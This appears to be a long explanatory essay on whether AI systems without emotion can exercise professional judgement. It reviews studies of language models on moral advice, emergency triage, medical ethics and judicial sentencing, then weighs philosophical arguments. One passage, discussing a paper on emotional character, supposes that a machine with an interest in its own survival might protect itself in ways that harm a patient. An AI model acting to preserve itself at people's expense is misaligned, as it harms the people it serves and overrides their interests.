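A paper warning chart has no affect. The delivery robot is a less clear case, because its prediction errors do a little of what affect does, although nothing seems to be good or bad for the robot. The agent that Solms and colleagues describe does more of what affect does, since it has several needs and changes its priorities to suit the circumstances. Whether it feels anything depends on a disputed theory of consciousness, and the proposed test would not settle the question.

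Current language models are probably not affect-free in the strict sense. They contain states that influence their choices in some of the ways emotions influence ours, even if Peiris is right that those states represent situations. But the evidence that the states have a valence of their own is weak, and none of these experiments shows that a model feels anything.

This makes language models hard to use as tests of the constitutive claim. If a model judged patients' needs well, that would not show that a system with nothing like affect could do so, because the model might be relying on patterns learned from human emotion. Its success would be more of a problem for people who hold that a judge has to *feel*, but they could answer that the model was only repeating what people who feel had written.

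Researchers might learn more by suppressing the emotion directions and having the model rank the same patients again. If its medical knowledge stayed the same but its rankings got worse, it would resemble Elliot in that respect. But Peiris could point out that suppressing desperation might also have removed the model's information about which patients were running out of options.

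## How well language models judge what matters (2023–2026)

Researchers can test how well a language model judges without settling what goes on inside it. Most published tests give the model cases and compare its verdicts with people's. Others check whether it notices something important that nobody has mentioned, or whether it changes its verdict for no good reason.

### Advice that people rate highly

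Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong. The participants did not know which explanations came from GPT-4 and which from university students, and they rated GPT-4's higher.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding standard than students by comparing GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

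These ratings show which advice people found convincing. The Flemish researchers could check whether an uneasy doctor had been right by seeing which children turned out to have a serious infection, but nobody can check in the same way whether a woman ought to forgive her brother. Readers may also prefer advice because it is fluent or kind, or because it agrees with them. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that GPT-4's style explains its high ratings.

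One remedy is to make the styles alike. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, then asked people with experience of ethical decisions to compare its advice with his. In a related study from 2023, Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke found that people recruited online chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's about 60 per cent of the time. Business students and a panel of academics and clergy had no significant preference. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as a distinguished ethicist even with the more expert readers, but they were still rating how useful the advice seemed. Newer models would probably get higher ratings, which would have the same limitation.

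Ordinary people's opinions are sometimes part of the standard. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, so a model that predicts ordinary opinion is predicting something legally relevant. Arbel (2025) repeated three published studies of lay judgement with language models, in nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Like the human participants, the models judged negligence more by whether someone had behaved as others do than by whether a precaution was worth its cost. They also judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair. Legal textbooks give more weight to the cost test of negligence, so the models were not just repeating textbooks, although their training data may have included the original studies.

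*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) calls such a close match with people's judgements of reasonableness an impressive conceptual achievement, because nobody can fully list the factors behind those judgements or their weights. But a model that matches people this closely will also reproduce their mistakes.

### Whom to treat first

Medicine offers better tests of priorities. In 2024 Christopher Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4 doctors' notes on 10,000 pairs of emergency patients and asked which patient in each pair needed care more urgently. It agreed with the hospital's own triage in 89 per cent of pairs. On a sample of 500 pairs it scored 88 per cent, and a doctor who read the same notes scored 86 per cent. The task is close to that of the nurse who has to rank the quiet man above the woman in loud pain, except that a doctor had already examined the patients and written down what seemed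 important.

A 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched that January, gave worse results. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the service 60 cases written by clinicians and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative's opinion. The service recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but across all the emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough 52 per cent of the time. In some cases involving a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going straight to hospital.

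That pattern would be expected if the system had learned the famous cases better than the danger they have in common. It doesn't prove this, because the less famous emergencies may be harder, and a real user could have answered follow-up questions. OpenAI may also have improved the service since.

Shelly Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested several commercial models on medical ethics by making small changes to well-known cases. In one case, parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs to survive, and the usual answer is that doctors should override them. The researchers changed the case so that the parents agreed to the transfusion, but many of the models still recommended overriding their refusal. Testing the models only on the original case would not have revealed this error, because the same recommendation would have seemed sound.

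Earlier results on health care ethics were mediocre. In 2023, researchers gave ChatGPT the Moral Competence Test, which asks people to rate arguments for and against a controversial decision. People score high if they rate good arguments highly, whichever side the arguments support. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* reports average scores of 29 out of 100 for GPT-4 and 19 for GPT-3.5, and both models' scores varied a good deal between attempts. Both models are now old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

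### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

The hardest part of the nurse's job is noticing what matters, and the writer of a case has nearly always done that already. If a prompt describes a patient as paler than yesterday and answering in fewer words, its writer has picked out those signs and left out irrelevant details such as the curtains. People who write to an advice column have likewise already decided what their problem is. A model can therefore do very well on such cases without showing that it would have noticed what mattered on its own.

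In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues reviewed earlier tests and found that most presented moral problems with the relevant features already highlighted, scored the verdict more than the reasoning, and rarely checked whether a model could tell that it needed more information. They then compared six leading models of the time with professional philosophers and with people who had no training in ethics. On standard cases, the models generally did better than the untrained people. In a second experiment, the researchers buried the morally relevant details among irrelevant ones, and several of the models did significantly worse than the human participants.

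This is the most direct evidence about noticing, the ability that emotion is supposed to supply, and it counts against the models. But the result held for only several of the six models, so language models don't seem inherently unable to notice. The models are also more than a year old, and a newer one might do better.

Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen gave language models accounts of real quarrels from an online forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) reports that the models in that study overlooked emotional cues that human readers relied on to reach a verdict.

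Noticing what matters also includes realising that someone has left something out. In a trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in 2026, 1,298 people in Britain decided what was wrong with an imaginary patient and how urgently the patient needed help. Given the full description, the models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. Participants who described the case to a model in their own words named one less than 35 per cent of the time, no more often than a control group without the models. Some had left out important symptoms, such as a stiff neck, and the models had not drawn them out as a good triage nurse would have.

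HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, partly tests whether models can judge what matters. Doctors wrote scoring criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, and the model being tested cannot see the criteria. The best model at the time, o3, scored 60 per cent overall. Models did better at recognising emergencies than at asking for missing information.

All of these tests begin with a question to the model, whereas the nurse noticed the quiet man while doing something else. An equivalent test would give a model a dull job, such as correcting the grammar in a hospital's discharge letters, and include one letter that prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. A model that corrected the grammar without mentioning the prescription would fail, even if it could discuss drug allergies well when asked.

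### Verdicts that change for no good reason

Some people have proposed chatbots as moral advisers because a chatbot has no emotions to interfere with its judgement. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) mentions this idea in its introduction, but reports that ChatGPT gave different answers at different times on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. People's judgements followed whichever answer they had been shown.

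Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared the moral judgements of models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with those of representative samples of Americans. People tend to think it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing, which psychologists call *omission bias*. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", unlike the human participants. Such a model might say no both when asked whether to end a relative's treatment and when asked whether to continue it.

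Cheung and colleagues found the same biases with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. The biases may therefore have nothing to do with the models' lack of emotion, and developers might be able to remove them.

Saim and Jiang tested how emotion affects models' judgements of acceptability. They took 4,678 disputed situations from an online forum and had GPT-5.1 add a positive or a negative emotion to each. For example, "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became something the narrator did while feeling joy or remorse. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

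They also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, arranged in groups of four. For example, a person might expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she has cheated on him. The researchers gave all four claims in a group the same emotion and counted how often the unreasonable claims then scored higher than the reasonable ones.

| Model | Average change, positive emotion | Average change, negative emotion | Order reversed, positive emotion | Order reversed, negative emotion |
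|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions make models more lenient, that negative emotions make them harsher, and that smaller models shift more. The finding about size holds up well, but the one about direction is less general, because only four of the seven models followed the pattern for both positive and negative emotions on the forum situations.

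It is also debatable whether the added emotions were irrelevant. Some of the rewritten versions said that the narrator acted "out of" an emotion, and compassion is a different motive from disgust. Remorse made the models more lenient, as it does many people. The reversals are harder to defend, because joy does not make cheating on a boyfriend a better reason than an anniversary to expect dinner.

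For comparison, four people rated 100 of the forum situations. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.20 with a positive emotion and 0.25 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang take this as a sign that emotion does not systematically shift people's ratings as it does models' ratings. But four people is a very small sample, and they disagreed. Their changes for negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. They also rated all three versions of each situation, so they may have noticed that only the emotion differed, whereas the models rated each version separately. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's small shifts show good judgement or a failure to respond to relevant cues.

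Ramaswamy and colleagues found that in borderline cases, ChatGPT Health was much more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care, if a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. This instability could hurt someone. A relative's opinion is sometimes good evidence, as the Flemish doctors found when parents said that an illness was different from earlier ones, but a relative saying that it's probably nothing is much weaker evidence.

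### The sympathetic defendant

The best-known comparison between a model and working professionals involves judges. It uses the war-crimes appeal from Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), in which judges had 55 minutes to decide a single question of law. The study used four versions of the case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported or went against the lower court's decision.

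The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the rates at which they upheld it differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention what the defendant was like. The study could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent, because only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions and the researchers had deliberately made the precedent weak.

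In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o. Its decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant was, the reverse of the judges' pattern. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, GPT-4o sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but always treated them as legally irrelevant.

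On one reading, GPT-4o was right to dismiss them and was the fairer judge. A judge who departed from precedent for a good reason could have written it down. The judges gave no such reason, which suggests that sympathy influenced them without their realising it, much as a football result seems to have influenced the judges in Louisiana.

Posner and Saran favour the opposite reading, that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because judges can set a rule aside when following it would have bad results. They argue that because GPT-4o decided as the students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. That inference is hasty, because students could be better at ignoring a defendant's charm even though they are surely worse at running a trial or assessing a witness.

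In an April 2026 lecture, Posner suggested why a model might behave this way. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that AI learns the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. Anyone who learned from the written reasons of Spamann and Klöhn's judges, for example, would conclude that only the law had mattered.

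Posner also described a later experiment that asked which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models made no mistakes and applied the rules consistently, which is clearly a virtue on a question of this kind.

### Bias or blindness?

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, decide cases where law and justice conflict. It reports six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The human participants weighed law and justice against each other. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid.

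These models could evidently recognise what justice required, since they decided by it on request. But they failed to weigh it against the law unless told which to apply. The result also counts against the claim in Posner and Saran's summary that GPT-4o's formalism is deeply embedded in its architecture. All three models have since been superseded, and their successors may behave differently.

Sympathy is easier to defend in decisions about contracts. *AI and the Law*, Katz's account of his research, describes experiments in which the other party to a contract falls into genuine hardship. People sometimes gave up a right or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally right. This is hard to call freedom from bias, because a person deciding whether to insist on her rights has good reason to consider how doing so would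 affect the other party.

Sympathy can still affect models' judgments. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) examined models including Claude Sonnet 4 for two human biases. The models were less likely than people to judge someone favourably because of prestige, but they showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to see people as morally better because someone has wronged them. A judge who used such a model might get advice that is unaffected by sympathy for the defendant but too strongly influenced by sympathy for the victim.

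*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. That is an improvement if the judges differed because of their moods, but a model could be even more consistent by giving every violent offender six years, whatever the facts of the case. The paper measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, so any prejudice the judges shared would count as correct.

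A better experiment would change one fact, such as whether a defendant shows remorse, and ask both whether a statute covers what he did and what his sentence should be. Remorse should make no difference to the first answer, but it may properly reduce the sentence. A judge who lets it affect both answers is biased, while one who lets it affect neither overlooks a relevant fact. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark published in October, is meant to detect two opposite failures, rigid use of rules and discretion without grounds.

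Even that would count only verdicts. In a published conversation about Posner and Saran's study, Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor, discuss what happens when the law requires a bad result. Norton says she will "hold my nose" and follow the law. But before ruling, she warns the lawyers and suggests they settle, and when she rules, she may add a footnote saying she dislikes the outcome or urge the higher court to reconsider. An experiment like Spamann and Klöhn's would record her as a strict formalist, the same as GPT-4o, even though she had seen how the rule would affect the person in front of her.

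## The arguments for and against affect-free judgement (2019–2026)

Judge Norton and GPT-4o might rule the same way in the same case, yet several philosophers would say that only Norton had judged it. In its simplest form, their argument goes like this:

1. Professional judgement requires tracking what matters.
2. Tracking what matters requires affect.
3. An affect-free system has no affect.
4. So an affect-free system cannot make professional judgements.

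The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Hardly anyone would deny that professionals have to track what matters, since a doctor who gave every patient the same pills would not be exercising judgement. An affect-free system lacks affect by definition, though today's language models may not be affect-free. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about the *affect premise*, the claim that tracking what matters requires affect.

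People often claim, without much argument, that judgement needs emotion. Andrew Likierman, in London Business School's *Good news for humans*, lists seven groups of things that machines lack, including consciousness, an ear for irony, and emotion or empathy. He says all our major judgements involve some combination of these. But he does not explain what would go wrong with a particular judgement if only the emotion were missing.

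### Caring whether the answer is right

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gave a fuller argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished judgement from *reckoning*, the calculation that computers excel at. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his description of judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". By "dispassionate" Smith meant fair and open-minded, but he thought a judge still has to care about the world. Like Haugeland, he held that nothing matters to a computer.

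On Smith's account, a system must be able to tell appearance from reality and must care about the difference. Suppose a thermometer reads 25°C for a patient who is sitting up and chatting. A nurse who cares whether the number is true will take his temperature again, while a program that only adds up points will treat him as an emergency.

Engineers could add a check that rejects impossible readings, and it would work without caring about anything. It would miss faults nobody had thought of, just as the list protected the robot from a bomb but not from a gas leak. A system that had learned to notice inconsistencies might catch some of those faults.

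*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, a review of Smith's book in Philosophy Now, claims that no existing algorithm could even in principle balk at an impossible input or express moral outrage at a result. It says that a program labelling a picture "cat" is a very different achievement from one refusing to apply the label because the cat would then end up on the dinner menu. Language models now point out some impossible inputs and refuse some requests on moral grounds. Smith's defenders can reply that the models do this without caring, much as Haugeland's defenders say about translation.

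### Knowing what pain is

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that act exactly as we do but feel nothing. She thinks neither these "moral zombies" nor algorithms can be moral agents, because a being that does not feel cannot value anything. In her view, a value could only be an item on a list for a machine without feeling, perhaps with a numerical weight.

In one of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. She does not require a judge to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour because other pains give some idea of what hers is like. Ruth, who had been homesick but had never grieved, would meet this standard.

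But the zombie in Véliz's example does move its foot. If it would also move for a man who only winced, and stay where it was if the woman were joking, its behaviour would change with what was at stake, which is all tracking means here. The example is about what it takes to act *for* a moral reason and to deserve praise or blame, and Véliz could be right about that even if the zombie never made a mistake.

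She also argues that machines will make mistakes because programmers can only give them stand-ins for what matters, such as "do not make people cry" in place of "do not make people suffer". Vaccinating a child is right even though the child cries. The programmers can add an exception for vaccinations, but, as with Meehl's professor and his broken leg, they cannot foresee every exception. People use stand-ins too, since nobody perceives another person's suffering directly, and the nurse had to go by her patient's colour and silence. Véliz could answer that the nurse knows what those signs mean. That leaves the question of whether a machine can learn this from what people have written.

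### Right feeling, and a life of one's own

Other philosophers start from Aristotle, who thought a virtuous person does the right thing with the right feelings. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character*, some argue that robots cannot be virtuous because they lack right feeling, choice and practical wisdom.

Aristotle distinguished the virtuous person from the *continent* one, who does the right thing against her inclinations. A tired surgeon who longs to go home but stays to check on a patient is only continent that night. Her patient gets the same care, and no hospital would discipline her for her feelings. A surgeon who never wanted to check on her patients would plausibly stop doing it eventually, but this applies to people with competing inclinations, and a system that never wants to go home has no such temptation to overcome.

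*Functional Emotion Without Character* sets three conditions for emotional character, meaning a stable set of dispositions to feel and respond:

- The system needs stakes of its own. It can ignore a sentence saying that its battery is low, but it cannot ignore a flat battery.
- It needs continuity over time, so that past events change how it evaluates new ones, even when nobody puts a record of them in front of it.
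- It needs an integrated model of itself, which makes that history its own and keeps its values steady when its instructions change.

The paper warns that a system could meet all of these conditions and still be vicious, and it does not claim that correct judgement depends on them. A machine with an interest in its own survival might protect itself in ways that harm a patient. Courts expect judges to withdraw from cases where they have a personal stake.

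Steady values are more important for tracking. The paper cites a 2024 study by Grgur Kovač and colleagues, which found that language models' rankings of values became less stable as conversations got longer. A model that ranked the same patients differently at the end of a long conversation, when nothing relevant had changed, would not be tracking what mattered. But values can be steady without affect, just as the rankings on a printed chart stay the same.

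The paper also describes practical wisdom in a way that leaves its source open. It writes an agent's action as

a = π(x, ĉ)

where x is the agent's internal state, ĉ is its own estimate of the situation, and π is the policy that turns these into an action. Two nurses with the same policy may act differently because only one of them has seen that the quiet man is in trouble. Her ĉ is more accurate. People may depend on feeling to form a good estimate, but nothing in the formula requires it.

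### Could a Vulcan care?

The affect premise could mean that a judge has to feel something, or only that it needs internal states that function as affect does. One way to separate these readings is to imagine a being that is conscious but has no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, calls such beings *philosophical Vulcans*, after the *Star Trek* species.

Chalmers asks whether it would be wrong to kill a Vulcan, but his description of one also bears on caring. He thinks a Vulcan could have the goal of advancing science or helping those around it. It would judge the goal important, and that judgement could move it to act. People do many mundane things without feeling anything about them. Neuroscientists distinguish *wanting* from *liking* and argue that each can occur without the other. Someone could insist that caring involves affect by definition, but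 Chalmers says a Vulcan who lived by the things it judged important would still value those things in some sense.

Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, warns that Vulcans are easy to imagine wrongly. An injured motorcyclist whose anaesthetic has numbed every sensation can still feel pleased that he survived. A Vulcan could not feel even that pleasure, so a Vulcan scientist would never be pleased by a discovery or disappointed by a failed experiment. Smithies also holds that feeling a desire for something involves pleasure at the thought of having it, or displeasure at the thought of not having it. On that view, Vulcans have no feelings of desire.

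Yet Smithies accepts that a person can consciously judge something good or bad without feeling pleasure or displeasure. The two philosophers disagree about whether a Vulcan's life matters morally, but neither says that a person must feel a value judgement when making it. Both leave open how a Vulcan would find out what is important.

A Vulcan nurse who dropped what she was doing to phone the doctor would also need some state that gave the patient's trouble priority and moved her to act. That state would do much of what affect does. The Vulcan example therefore counts more against the claim that a judge has to feel than against the claim that a judge needs something like affect.

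*Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) argues that a being can be autonomous without being a *welfare subject*, meaning something whose life can go well or badly for it. If Mogensen is right, a system might govern itself even if it had nothing to gain or lose.

### Valuations learned from other people

Another objection to the affect premise is that a judge can learn its values from others. We can gain knowledge of value by taking another person's word, and a great many people have expressed their fear, grief and relief in letters, complaints, novels and medical case reports. A language model trained on this writing might learn what harms people, and how much they mind it, without having any affect of its own.

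According to this reply, even if somebody had to feel something for anyone to learn what is bad, a judge does not have to feel it again. The weaker claim, that somebody had to feel something, is quite plausible, but it does not support the conclusion that an affect-free system cannot judge.

Mitchell makes the same observation as a criticism in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, where she says that language models receive the world "on a silver platter" in the form of human writing. Medical students also learn a good deal from writing, but they go on to meet patients and may find that the textbook left something out. A system that depends on the written record could go wrong when a situation is new, people's concerns change, or the record leaves some people out.

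In February 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Nobody had experience of human cloning, but the idea repelled many people. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued that their repugnance expressed a wisdom they could not fully put into words.

Emotion let people judge cloning immediately, even though it was new. It is harder to show that they judged correctly, and Kass admitted that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. A system without affect could have reasoned from related cases, such as identical twins, or children whose parents want them to be copies of somebody else. It might also have treated cloning as just another fertility treatment. Emotion seems more useful for making people stop and think about a new case than for deciding it. Current language models can fail to stop and think, as some did when they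 recommended overriding parents who had already agreed to a transfusion.

What people care about can change. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90 per cent of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues put the same questions to doctors at another American hospital, and 97 per cent preferred to tell them. A system trained on the medical writing of 1961 would probably have advised doctors not to tell patients, and would have kept doing so until someone retrained it.

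The doctors of 1961 had met many cancer patients, but their emotions had not led them to be honest. Oken thought that the doctors' own feelings about cancer explained their policy of withholding the diagnosis better than any experience of what happened when patients knew. Emotion may therefore have delayed the change, but patients who wanted the truth and resented being lied to also gave doctors a reason to change. A system without affect could learn about such a shift from new writing if people keep expressing what they want. The shift would be harder to detect if much of the new writing came from machines trained on older writing.

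Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on premature babies with a drug that stopped them moving and very little anaesthetic. Many doctors believed that newborns felt little or no pain. The medical literature contained no accounts from the babies themselves, so a system trained on it would have inherited the doctors' belief.

The surgeons had ordinary emotions and could see their patients, but they still misjudged the babies' pain, perhaps partly because a paralysed baby cannot cry or struggle. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a small trial in which some premature babies received a strong painkiller during surgery. Their stress hormones rose much less than those of the other babies, and they had fewer complications. Blood tests had revealed a stress response that the surgeons had missed despite their sympathy, and a machine can read blood tests. But Anand had begun studying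 the question after seeing how ill babies were when they came back from operations. Someone at the bedside can notice a person who is missing from the record, while a system needs another source of information about that person and a reason to use it.

### What feeling gets wrong

Likierman sees machines' lack of emotion as a weakness, but also as a strength, because they never get carried away by greed or fear. The psychologist Paul Bloom made a similar complaint about empathy in *Against Empathy* (2016), where he used the word to mean feeling what we think someone else feels. He compared empathy to a spotlight, because it picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark.

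One of Bloom's examples is an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri, a ten-year-old girl waiting for medical treatment. Participants could move her up the list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt moved her up, compared with about a third of those told to stay objective. Empathy is also a poor guide to the scale of a harm, since news of a thousand deaths does not hurt a thousand times as much as news of one. A program can take into account both the other children and the number of deaths.

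Bloom favoured compassion guided by reasoning. Compassion is a concern for other people that does not require sharing their distress, but it usually involves affect, so he was not recommending judgement without affect. His evidence is against relying on one kind of feeling, and it leaves open whether a being that had never felt anything could know why Sheri's treatment mattered.

His argument is also hard to combine with the argument from inheritance. People write far more about one missing child than about thousands who die of malaria. A system that learns its values from human writing may learn the same partiality, and some language models seem to show it even more strongly than people do. Human writing also contains the corrections that Hume, Smith and Bloom proposed, so a system could learn those as well. But its developers would have to check that it applied them, rather than assume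 that a machine without feelings would be impartial.

### Answering for the verdict

Véliz's case is strongest on accountability. Professionals decide on behalf of others and have to answer to them, so professional judgement requires more than verdicts that are always correct. An accountable person can recognise other people's claims on her, and others can blame or punish her if she ignores them. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell might make a good show but would not punish it, because it does not value its freedom.

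This means that a machine cannot take a doctor's place in a disciplinary hearing, but it does not rule out a hospital using the machine's verdict. Staff answer for how they use a laboratory analyser's measurement of the potassium in a blood sample, and a doctor could similarly take responsibility for a program's ranking of patients. Véliz herself says that people are responsible for the tools they create and manage, and she worries that they will blame the tools instead.

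That worry is reasonable, because taking responsibility can become a formality. If a doctor has two minutes to approve a program's ranking of forty patients and cannot find out why one of them was put last, she can hardly justify the ranking she signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that technology complicates the question of who is responsible, partly because it affects what decisions people make and how they make them. To take real responsibility for the ranking, the doctor needs time to examine it, the authority to overrule it, and enough judgement of her own to tell when she should.

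A company can pay compensation without feeling anything, so some kinds of accountability do not depend on affect. But a patient's family may also want the person who made the decision to explain it, understand what it did to them and be sorry. On Véliz's view, a program cannot be sorry, even if it can write an apology.

### Being there

Being present to the person affected is separate from deciding correctly or answering for the decision. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021) that medical care needs a kind of empathy that AI cannot have. They describe it as imagining, guided by emotion, what a particular moment is like for a particular patient.

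They cite evidence that patients benefit from a doctor's empathy in three ways. First, it may encourage them to say more. A patient may mention anxiously that her headache kept coming back, then wait to see how the doctor responds before she goes on. Second, patients who think their doctor is genuinely worried are more likely to trust the doctor, and that trust makes them more likely to follow treatment. Patients don't follow about half of medical recommendations. Third, cancer patients who feel that the doctor empathises with them during the diagnosis cope better afterwards and look for treatment more actively.

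Montemayor and colleagues do not object to using AI for diagnosis. But their headache example shows that diagnosis and care are hard to separate, because a diagnosis depends partly on what the patient is willing to say.

All these benefits depend on what the patient perceives, so a convincing imitation might produce at least some of them. Montemayor and colleagues reply that the imitation would deceive patients, and that even if patients knew they were talking to a machine, calling its responses empathy would lower what they expect from people. These are good reasons not to pass a machine off as a caring person, but they do not show that it would misjudge what a patient needed.

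They also argue that AI has no intention to help, so it could respond to someone's needs only by accident. This seems wrong if the responses change reliably with the needs. A nurse who phones about bed nine every night, whatever the patient's condition, is right only by accident when the patient is in danger. A system that could tell when that patient was in danger would not be right by accident.

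Montemayor and colleagues say that a person can give empathy without having any particular conscious feeling, as long as she is an emotional being who pays close attention to the patient and follows the shifts in his emotions. A doctor who felt numb after a long shift might still do this. Their argument is therefore more about attention and motivation than about what the doctor feels at the time, although they call what AI lacks "experienced" empathy.

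Some professional work needs this kind of presence more than other work does. A radiologist may never meet her patient, who needs her to read the scan correctly and answer for any mistake. A defendant needs a fair sentence, but he may also want to speak to someone who can understand what prison would mean for his children. A system might correctly work out that it was time to phone the dying man's daughter, and the hospital could answer for that decision, but she might still want the call to come from someone who had been sitting with him.
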